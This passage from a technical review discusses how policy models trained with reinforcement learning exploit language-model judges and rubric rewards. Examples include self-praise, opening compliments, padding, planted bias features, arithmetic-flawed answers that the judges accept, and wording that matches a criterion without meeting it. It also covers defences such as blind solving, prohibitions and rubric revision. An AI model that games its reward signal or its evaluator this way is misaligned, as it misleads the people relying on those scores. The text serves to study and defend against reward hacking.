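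In blind solving, the strictest version, the judge never sees the candidate. It solves the problem itself, and a program compares its answer with the candidate's. On the full test set, this gave an FPR of about 1% and a TPR of 97%. The 4B judge could evidently already tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but the ordinary prompt did not make it use that ability.

Zhou's explanation is that a judge that can see a candidate answer scores how plausible it looks. The comparison of prompts supports this, but commit-first judging differs from the recompute prompt in two ways. It makes the judge write its own answer first, and it doesn't let the judge accept a candidate that doesn't match that answer. Under the recompute prompt, the judge still chose the score. Testing a judge that had to answer first but could then give any score would show which change matters more. The judges may also have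 done different amounts of reasoning. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens, while the blind solver could use up to 2,048.

### The bound on false positives

Commit-first judging has a property that no instruction to be careful can provide. Let $A$ be the policy's answer and $S$ the judge's own. The judge accepts only if $S = A$. When $A$ is wrong, a match means that $S$ is wrong too, so

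$$\text{FPR} = \Pr(S = A \mid A \text{ wrong}) \le \Pr(S \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong})$$

If the judge's answer does not depend on the candidate once the question is fixed, the right-hand side is one minus the judge's accuracy at solving those questions. A designer can measure that accuracy before training. The policy cannot change that accuracy by writing more persuasively, because the judge does not use the policy's writing to reach its answer.

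Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false positive rate (FPR) could be at most 7%. The measured rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem usually differ. If the judge is wrong 7% of the time and matches the policy's wrong answer in a sixth of those cases, the FPR is about 1.2%.

The bound can also be used to test whether the candidate influenced the judge. The recompute prompt's FPR of 0.719 exceeds 0.07 by 0.649, far more than an independent solver could produce. From this excess, Zhou calculates that the judge's answer depended on the candidate by at least $2 \times 0.649^2 \approx 0.84$ nats, or about 1.2 bits. The calculation treats every acceptance as a match between two answers, although the recompute prompt did not require the judge to produce its own answer.

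The drawback is that if a problem has only one right answer, the judge accepts a correct candidate exactly when its own answer is also correct. If the judge can't solve the problem, the policy gets no reward for a correct answer, and if both make the same mistake, the policy gets a reward for a wrong answer. A blind solver therefore trains the policy to agree with the solver, which works well only while that solver is usually right.

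### Blind solving as the training reward

A check that catches old exploits may fail once a policy trains against it, so Zhou repeated the self-play runs with blind solving as the reward. Over three runs of two rounds each, the Qwen3-4B solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 1%. In the corresponding runs with the ordinary judge, the false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%.

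The result also held for the Gemma policy, with Qwen3-4B as the blind solver. The solver's acceptance rate followed the true accuracy almost exactly in all three runs. In one run, acceptance on the full test set fell from 19.2% to 17.5% while accuracy fell from 19.4% to 17.7%. The same Qwen model accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from two of the hacked Gemma runs when used as an ordinary judge, but 1% or less when used as a blind solver.

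But the safe reward did not make the policy better at mathematics. Accuracy stayed roughly flat for Qwen and fell by nearly two points in the Gemma run just described. The exact-match control gained only three points, so the set-up left little room for improvement under any reward. These runs show that blind solving can keep the reward from diverging from actual correctness, but they leave open whether a policy can learn much from it.

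Zhou's policies were also unusually weak for their size. They had to reply in a short fixed format with their reasoning mode switched off, which is why a 4B model got only about 20% of grade-school problems right. The same model solved 93% of them as a judge, so it could solve nearly everything the policy got wrong. A self-judge would not normally have such a large advantage.

In a more typical case, with invented numbers, the policy and its self-judge both reason freely and each solve 90 of 100 problems. Because they are copies of one model, the judge also fails on eight of the ten problems the policy gets wrong. The FPR on those ten wrong answers could therefore be as high as 80%, not the 10% that the judge's overall accuracy suggests. If the policy and judge give the same wrong answer on half of their shared failures, the FPR is 40%.

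By the gap formula, wrong acceptances can add at most ten points to the reward when accuracy is 90%. But they would occur on the problems the policy most needs to learn from.

### When the judge gets the problem wrong

The coding problems from the earlier comparison of strict and lenient prompts are a harder test, because the policy could reason in full and no judge solved every problem. Zhou had each Qwen3 judge choose among the same 16 programs per problem and measured the gap on its choices. The second column below shows the results when the judge first had to sketch its own algorithm, and the third shows the results when it first had to write a complete program.

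| Judge | Judges the program shown | Sketches its own solution first | Writes its own program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reported | 0.308 | not reported |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3 14B | not reported | 0.225 | 0.197 |

The 1.7B judge got slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The 8B judge improved, and its gap fell to zero with a single candidate per problem. But a gap of more than 0.2 remained when choosing from 16 candidates, and the 14B judge did little better. Programs that solve the same problem can look very different, so the judge still has to decide whether the candidate's approach agrees with its own, and persuasion can influence that decision.

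Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight small Python programs per round for 12 rounds, and each later round started from the two best programs of the round before. Half of a program's score came from tests visible to the search and half from Claude Opus 4.8 with a widely used judge prompt. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked. Gozel counted a program as a divergence if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

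One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. With the ordinary judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in another had a bug that merged intervals with a gap between them, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. With commit-first judging, no programs had the bug in either run.

On the other informative task, parsing written durations, the method increased divergences from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed input and passed only two thirds of the hidden tests. One run recovered. In the other, the search converged on the judge's mistake, and the programs ended with a reported score of 0.99 but exactly the same hidden score as the judge's solution.

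A simple check might have predicted this. Gozel asked each judge to solve each task three times and ran the hidden tests on the solutions. Opus never solved the duration task and solved the interval task once. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and when it served as an ordinary judge on that task, only four of 96 programs diverged. A judge's ability to solve the particular task was therefore a better guide to how well it would judge than its size or price.

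Three attempts are too few to set a threshold, though. Opus solved the task where commit-first judging worked perfectly only one more time in three than the task where it failed. The judge also solves each task only once per run. If its true success rate on the interval task is one in three, the two clean runs were partly luck, since a wrong solution in either could have made the bug the standard for every later program. Asking for several solutions and checking that they agree would reduce this risk, but it would take more computation and would not catch a mistake that the judge makes every time.

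Gozel also examined the default judge prompts in eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 prompts for tasks where commit-first judging would apply used it. Nine told the judge to solve the problem with the candidate already in view, as Zhou's recompute prompt did. All nine descended from one template, as a copied typing error shows. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators and so has an interest in such findings, but has published the run records and the tests.

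### Mistakes that judge and policy share

The bound still holds when the judge's errors are correlated with the policy's, but it then offers less protection. A self-judge gets the least protection because it has the same knowledge gaps and habits as the policy.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models as solvers and judges on nine kinds of task. Models gained least from judging their own answers, more from judging others in their family, and most from judging a different family. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family. The judges read the candidate answers, and the policies had not trained against them, so these results describe the start of a training run. Zhou's experiments show that training can then remove much of the advantage of using a judge from a different family.

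For a judge that solves the problem itself, the important figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer. Published figures seem to conflict. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them.

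The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and it comes largely from multiple-choice tests, where there are only a few wrong answers to choose from. The 9.6% figure includes questions that Llama answered correctly, so it is closer to the FPR that a blind solver from another family would have on the errors the policy makes most consistently. A copy of the policy would accept nearly all of those errors because it would make them too. Sampling the self-judge many times and taking the majority would not help, since most of the samples would repeat the same error.

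So the blind solver should preferably come from another model family, as it did in Zhou's Gemma runs, and should answer with a number or a short phrase rather than choose from a list. Using another family removes part of the appeal of self-rewarding training, which was that it didn't need a second capable model.

### Answers that cannot be matched

All of this works only if a program, or at least a simple comparison, can tell whether two answers match. A grade-school math problem has a single number as its answer, but two excellent letters of complaint or lesson plans may share hardly a sentence.

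The nearest equivalent for open-ended tasks is to have the judge write its own response first and use it as a reference. Shi and colleagues included this among the older prompts they compared, and it raised agreement with human preferences from 72.3% to 73.3% across their 11 open judges. The two largest judges gained 1.6 points and those with up to nine billion parameters gained 0.6, so more capable judges again seem to benefit more, but the effect is much smaller than the fall from 71.9% to 1.2% on GSM8K. The judge still decides which candidate it prefers, and only reads its own response alongside them. Zhou suggests that for such tasks the judge could commit in advance to a rubric or to tests that a program can run, but leaves both to future work.

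## Rubrics and explicit prohibitions for open-ended tasks

When a task has no single correct answer, a rubric sets the judge's criteria in advance. A person or a model lists what a good response should contain, and the judge checks each item instead of forming one overall impression. Ordinary code can then turn the checks into a reward.

### From criteria to a number

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a common form of the calculation. Each question has its own criteria, and criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for a fault. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds and $g_k = 0$ if it doesn't. The reward is

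$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

so a response earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and every fault it avoids, as a share of the total.

Suppose the question is how to treat a minor burn at home, and an invented rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 |
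| Warns against putting ice on the burn | 2 |
| Contains a false medical claim | −2 |

A response that meets the first two criteria and makes no false claim scores (5 + 3 + 2) / 12, or 0.83. A response that meets the first three but recommends toothpaste also scores 0.83. Most people would prefer the first response, but training on this score does not favor it. A second or third false claim would not lower the score further, because the last criterion is either met or not.

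Other weaknesses are harder to see in the formula. No criterion mentions length, so a response can spread the advice over ten paragraphs without lowering its score. A policy can also match the wording of a criterion without meeting its purpose. For example, "see a doctor if necessary" doesn't say when to see one, but a lenient judge may accept it. The judge can also be biased within a single criterion, for example by crediting a confident, tidy response with a warning that it doesn't contain.

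Because the score is divided by the total weight, adding positive criteria weakens the prohibitions. Here, a false claim takes away 2/12 of the reward, or 17%. If the designer adds eight more positive criteria with a weight of 1 each, the same claim takes away only 10%, even though the weight on false claims is still 2.

### General principles and specific rules

Rubrics for individual questions are partly based on constitutional AI, a method that replaces human feedback with feedback from a model that follows a list of written principles. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, published in 2023, tested whether a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace the list. The largest dialogue models generalized from this principle and became harmless assistants with no stated interest in specific motives such as power, which the principle doesn't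 mention. The paper concludes that a general principle may partially avoid the need for a long list.

A general principle, such as doing what is best for humanity, relies on the judge to recognize a violation. That is reasonable for something like a desire for power, which a large model's training data covers extensively. It is less helpful for reward hacks, which are often minor, such as opening a response with a compliment. A judge can't easily work out whether that compliment is best for humanity, so developers tend to write a specific rule.

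The Chinese company Moonshot AI used both general and specific criteria to train Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025. For tasks without a checkable answer, K2 wrote several responses and ranked them by comparing pairs against written rubrics. Three core criteria covered clarity and relevance, natural and engaging conversation, and an objective tone without flattery or commentary on the conversation itself. Human annotators wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics could be mandatory. K2 could weigh the others against its own judgment of quality, so their weights were not fixed, unlike those in the formula above.

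Two more rules were meant specifically to prevent reward hacking. One banned opening a response with a compliment to the user or the question. The other banned any sentence or clause explaining why the response was good or how it had met the request, the same kind of self-praise that fooled the judge in Qwen-AgentWorld. Moonshot AI controlled length separately. It set a token limit for each type of task, then cut off and penalized responses that exceeded it.

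Moonshot AI acknowledges that this rubric may favour confident, assertive responses even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. It attributes this to the core criteria, which reward a single clear answer when the user expects a choice, and to the prohibitions, which discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". Neither prohibition mentions hedging, though. The rule on self-justification literally covers only claims that the response is good, but in practice it apparently extended to any comment by the model on its own response, including honest doubt. A policy trained on such verdicts can score higher by dropping its hedges, whether or not its answer is right, and none of the criteria specifically penalizes misplaced confidence.

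### Planting a bias and watching it grow

When a policy exploits a real rubric judge, several biases usually act at once, and nobody knows the true quality of the responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both problems by adding a known bias. One judge scored each response against the rubric, which gave a clean reward. A second judge looked only for an irrelevant feature and returned $b = 1$ if it found it. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on

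$$\text{proxy reward} = \text{clean reward} + 0.5\,b$$

The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed three-part structure. Wang and colleagues tried each one on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. They count a response as successful when its clean score exceeds 0.5, so a bonus of 0.5 was about as large as the clean score of a barely successful response.

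The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step at which two signals had both passed a threshold: the gap between the proxy and clean rewards, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature. The odds ratio in the table, calculated from the first 60 steps, is the odds that a successful response had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did.

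| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

On both tasks, hacking began later when the feature was less common among good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning explains this. While the policy is still improving, training reinforces whatever appears in successful responses, so a feature that accompanies success becomes more common even without the bonus. Self-praise appeared mostly in failed responses at first, so learning the task discouraged it.

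Exposure, or how often the policy writes a pattern at the start, affects when the pattern takes hold, but so does whether honest improvement makes the pattern more or less common. The two settings where hacking never began also fit this explanation, since the researchers think the policy rarely wrote those features. But six points are few, and the table leaves out both of these settings.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. The incidence of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bias, five of the six. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A shortcut that is difficult to write therefore spreads slowly. The size of the bonus had surprisingly little effect at this stage. The format took about 140 steps to go from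 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so once the bonus causes most of the variation in a group, increasing it hardly changes the advantages.

The damage varied across benchmarks. On IFBench, another test of instruction following, training on the clean reward alone raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the hacked policies scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, self-praise lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1. The other two hacked policies ended slightly above their starting point but below the 47.4 that clean training reached, so their loss shows only in comparison with the clean run. On Arena-Hard, which relies on a language model's comparisons, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 and the clean run scored 8.5, so checking the policy with a second judge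 would have been misleading.

Designers can prohibit only the hacks they have noticed. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searched the training logs for changes between early and late responses and had no access to the clean reward. It detected all six hacks and dated five to within 16 steps. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed three hacks.

### Criteria credited too easily

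Experiments with planted biases show how a weakness grows, but not which weaknesses real rubric judges have. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which was comparatively weak at applying rubrics, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses with the same rubrics and prompt, but their grades weren't used as rewards.

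Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members judged unsatisfied. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. In medical runs with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

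A rising reward gave no hint of when to stop. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward continued to rise. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric $C$ in the policy's own prompt, sample a response $o$ to question $x$, and average

$$\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)$$

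per token over many responses. This is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy comes to write, without seeing the rubric, the way it would if it could see it. In all four main runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward did.

The researchers also classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. On the burn question, an example would be a response that says to cool the burn but not for how long, when the criterion asks for both. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had said it, as it would if it credited a warning about ice that the response only implied. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a general match of topic, as it would if it credited "keep it cool" when the criterion asks for running water. The weak judge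 made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

The judge made the first kind of error even though its prompt told it to consider every part of a criterion and to answer "false" if any part was unmet. The error doesn't seem to come from assessing too many criteria at once, since grading each criterion in its own call changed agreement with medical experts' labels by less than 1.5 points in a separate check. A more promising remedy would be to split "mentions A and B" into two criteria and have code award the credit only if the judge accepts both, though the judge would still have to recognize A and B.

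### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly could reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model. The three models on the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

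This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Less than 9% depended on the response being true or on leaving something out. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could be wrong, bloated or misleading. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became 2.8 times as long on medical questions, and the number of false claims rose.

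The "rubric-free" judges still had a prompt, with instructions to score conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. The comparison is therefore less neutral than the term implies, and some of the preference for the starting model reflects those instructions. They explain the rise in false claims less easily. HealthBench can't resolve the question because it also grades with rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight rewards responses for including something, so a policy could improve on HealthBench for the same reason that it improved on its training rubrics.

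Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found a more extreme case with only two criteria. Their policy, a 3-billion-parameter model, had to predict the next line in an everyday conversation. The same model judged each prediction against the real next line, giving up to 1 point for similarity of meaning and up to 1 for including all the information in the real line. The total reached about 1.4 when the policy answered directly and 1.8 when it reasoned first.

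Meanwhile, the policy became worse at predicting what people say. The average log-probability it gave to the real lines fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with reasoning. That measure alone might exaggerate the damage, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model on a few kinds of answer and make all other text less probable. But in blind comparisons with the real line, two human annotators chose the starting model's prediction 36.5% of the time and never chose a judge-trained policy's. The policies had become wordy and over-accommodating. A prediction that included everything in the real line earned full marks for completeness, and no criterion penalized padding.

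Gandhi and colleagues tried hard to find a better rubric, but their models usually still hacked the reward. They also considered criteria for intention and style, which might have penalized wordiness, but dropped them because the scores agreed poorly with human ratings. Rubrics therefore omit some qualities because the judge can't assess them, and adding a line about those qualities would not help. The researchers succeeded when they dropped the judge and trained directly on the probability of the real lines. With reasoning, this raised the log-probability to −1.24 and the annotators' preference to just under 50%, about the rate expected if they couldn't tell the difference.

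### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric covers only the faults its author expected. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that explicit criteria can expose a shortcut but can miss behaviour that emerges later. The natural next step is to keep revising the rubric.

In *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), a second model revises the judge's rubric every ten training steps. It receives a sample of questions, the policy's responses, the judge's scores and the current rubric, and looks for scoring errors and signs of reward hacking. It then proposes a refined rubric for each sampled response, with new or more detailed criteria and adjusted scales, and merges the proposals into one rubric, which the judge uses until the next revision. Kim and colleagues call the method Meta Policy Optimization.

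The method was tested on persuasive essays with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and judges of 32 or 72 billion parameters, and the rubric was revised 40 times in one pass through the data. GPT-4o compared essays from the policies. When the 72-billion-parameter model revised the rubric, policies trained on evolving rubrics beat those trained on fixed ones, including a rubric written by experts. The best results came from using the 72-billion-parameter model as both judge and reviser, and the judge's size mattered more than the reviser's.

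The training curves, however, are hard to interpret because the revisions added criteria and widened the scales. This raised the maximum score, so the policy's raw reward could rise even if its essays stayed the same. The final comparison avoids that problem, but GPT-4o may be biased toward the same kinds of essays as the other judges.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) compared its policies with a stronger reference and was less encouraging about rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments. Each model judged its own responses, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert with limited time. To revise the rubric, a strong model read ten responses and the written assessments from the expert and the judge, then wrote new grading instructions.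 The researchers repeated this 10 or 20 times and averaged the scores from the three prompts that agreed best with the expert. When the expert's scores began to fall, they stopped training and wrote a new rubric.

The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% means training on the expert's scores directly.

| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
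| Original prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics revised from expert feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's written feedback | up to 100% | 100% |

The first revision helped with stories, but later ones added little. For research plans, revised rubrics did no better than the original prompt if training stopped at the right time. Ye and Benton interpret this to mean that once a policy has trained against a judge, changing the prompt does less and less to correct the judge's evaluation of it.

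Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's full assessments worked much better, and the written comments mattered. A judge trained only on the expert's scores quickly lost its agreement with the expert, and the policy began exploiting it sooner. A score of 40 out of 100 doesn't show whether the plot or the prose was at fault, so the judge may attribute it to some accidental feature of the story. But reaching 100% on stories still took a third as many expert assessments as training directly on the expert, while the rubrics that reached 35% took about a fiftieth as many.

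The two studies differ in judge size and revision timing, which could explain their results. Kim and colleagues' judges were at least 20 times the size of the policy, and the revisions came every ten steps, possibly before any exploit was well established. Ye and Benton's judges were the same size as the policy, and they revised the rubric only after the expert's scores had fallen. Rubric revision may work when it starts early and uses a large judge, even if it fails with a small judge later in training, but nobody has varied size and timing separately.

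Other methods target the rubric more directly. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* trains the model that writes the criteria, rewarding it when those criteria lead a small frozen judge to rank two of the policy's responses correctly. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every step, so that the policy can't tailor its responses to a fixed list, but it can't supply a criterion that the full rubric lacks, such as conciseness.

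### When a prohibition removes a hack

Suppose a bad habit raises a response's reward by $B$, perhaps because it makes the judge more generous on other criteria. A prohibition subtracts a penalty $P$ whenever the judge notices the habit, which happens with probability $d$. The habit still pays on average if

$$B > d\,P$$

In a weighted rubric, $P$ is the prohibition's share of the total weight, and it is often small. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, the criteria about truth and omissions made up 8.6% of the weight, and the starting model met about half of them. If the policy had broken all the ones the starting model met, it would have lost roughly 4 points of reward out of 100, while it gained about 13 from the criteria that reward content. A stricter judge would not change this trade-off, so the rubric needs larger penalties or a rule that sets the whole reward to zero for a serious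 fault.

A fault is most likely to be detected when it has a fixed form. A program can enforce Moonshot AI's token limit without error, and a policy can't get around it by rewording its response. The ban on opening compliments is also easy to apply, but a policy could evade it by moving the compliment to its second sentence. Whether it does so depends on whether the judge also rewards compliments there. In the masking experiments, even a perfectly enforced ban left the policy with another pattern to exploit, because the judge still scored everything else the same way.

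Prohibiting a fault may achieve very little if recognizing it takes judgement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* records all its attempts to correct a lenient judge of code quality. Two of the revisions capped the score for code with a known type of leak.

| Round | Change to the judge prompt | Scores matching the reference, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 |
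| 3 | Score limit for memory leaks in back-end code | 25 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 |
| 5 | Score limit for subscription leaks in user interfaces | 23 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 |

Only the last revision helped, and it didn't change the criteria. It beat the original prompt by just three repositories. This result also conflicts somewhat with Zhang and colleagues' training runs, in which judges that gave the verdict first usually produced the better policy.

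The final prompt matched 80% of the scores on the small subset used for tuning but only 51.9% on the full set. If the subset had 15 repositories, as the paper states in one place, the prompt was right on 12 of those and on only 16 of the other 39. Overfitting is the likely cause, but the drop may also partly reflect a difference in how the repositories were labelled. Engineers scored 15 by hand, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39.

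No prohibition would work well against the same paper's optimizer, which copied the vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The agent it was tuning became no better at finding defects in contracts, but every term the agent used was legitimate, so banning those terms would penalize a genuine explanation as much as an empty one. The criterion has to change so that the judge checks whether the explanation identifies the defect in the clause, whatever words it uses.

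## Stronger judges, reasoning judges and debate

If a judge can't recognize a fault, describing the fault in the prompt may not help. A designer can instead keep the prompt mostly unchanged and use a more capable judge, let the judge reason before scoring, or show it a critic's objections. Three studies from 2026 trained policies under such changes and tracked the learning curves.

### One question for eight judges

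In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K, the set of grade-school mathematics problems that Zhou also used. Eight frozen judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards. Wang tested 12 of the 16 possible policy–judge pairs, running each two to four times.

The judge prompt showed the problem and the policy's solution, then asked: "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." It contained no reference answer or criteria, and the judge wrote no reasoning. Wang measured how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" as its next word and converted this into a reward between 0 and 1, so even a slight gain in the judge's confidence raised the policy's reward. Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

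Before training, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger one 61%, when each always chose its most probable next word. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points at any checkpoint for any policy-judge pair, but the judge accepted more of the held-out answers in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded acceptance rates. With Qwen2.5 3B as the judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell to 25%.

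As a control, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so it could learn in this set-up when the reward was right. The smaller policy gained 0.022, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges is weak evidence against them. The larger policy's best average gain under a judge was 0.037, so even its peak results differ little between the judges and the control. The difference is clearer at step 150, when the larger policy was no more accurate than at the start under any of the judges.

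Accuracy on the training problems looked much better. It rose early in 11 of the 12 pairs, and for the smaller policy under Qwen2.5 7B it went from 23% to 47%. During training, a policy picks its words partly at random, so it often fails problems that it would solve with its most probable words. GRPO reduced this randomness. In the pair with the largest policy and Qwen2.5 3B, the accuracy of random samples on held-out problems rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but accuracy with the most probable words rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. The same happened early in the control runs. Even with perfect labels for the training samples, a designer could therefore mistake more consistent answers for better mathematics.

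### Onset and plateau

Wang describes each run by how soon the policy fools the judge and how far this goes. Both measures need a fixed standard for acceptance, so Wang set a threshold for each pair at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. If $\text{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate at that threshold before training, the *fooled fraction* is

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

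The value of $h$ starts at 0 and would reach 1 if the judge accepted every wrong answer. The *onset* is the first step at which $h$ is at least 0.3 in two consecutive five-step windows. (Wang also reports a threshold of 0.5.) The *plateau* is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150. When Qwen2.5 7B judged the smaller policy, its FPR rose from 16% to 47%, which gives a plateau of 0.31 / 0.84, or about 0.37.

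The table also gives the judge's *AUC* before training. This is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Policy | Judge | AUC before training | Onset (step) | Plateau | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (33% at start) | OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
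| | OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| 1.5B (61% at start) | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 | 47% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 | 43% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 | 44% |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 59% |
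| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% |

Judges that were better at telling answers apart before training ended with lower plateaus (Spearman correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less, but size predicts this poorly across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo).

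AUC is also only a rough guide to the plateau. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same AUC for the smaller policy, but their plateaus differed by 0.15. To find a better predictor, Wang chose the best of eight candidates on the first eight pairs and tested it on three new judges. Its plateau predictions were off by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.10 for AUC, but three judges are too few to settle which is better.

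In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide, which seems to contradict this result. But the exploits in that paper were planted strings that ordinary answers hardly ever contain. Wang's policies exploited ordinary mistakes, and AUC on their early answers measures how well the judge catches those mistakes.

### The mistakes the judges accepted

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. At step 57, the larger policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, gave the solution a reward of 0.82. A model of that size can usually add three such numbers if it writes out the sum, but this judge had to give its score without writing out any working first.

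Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that the judge had accepted but the automatic checker had marked wrong. The policy had planned the calculation wrongly in 127 of them, made an arithmetic slip in 54, and misread a quantity in 28. Most of the other 11 were correct or debatable. Accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than rejected ones, and Wang found none of the empty headings or stray symbols that fooled other judges.

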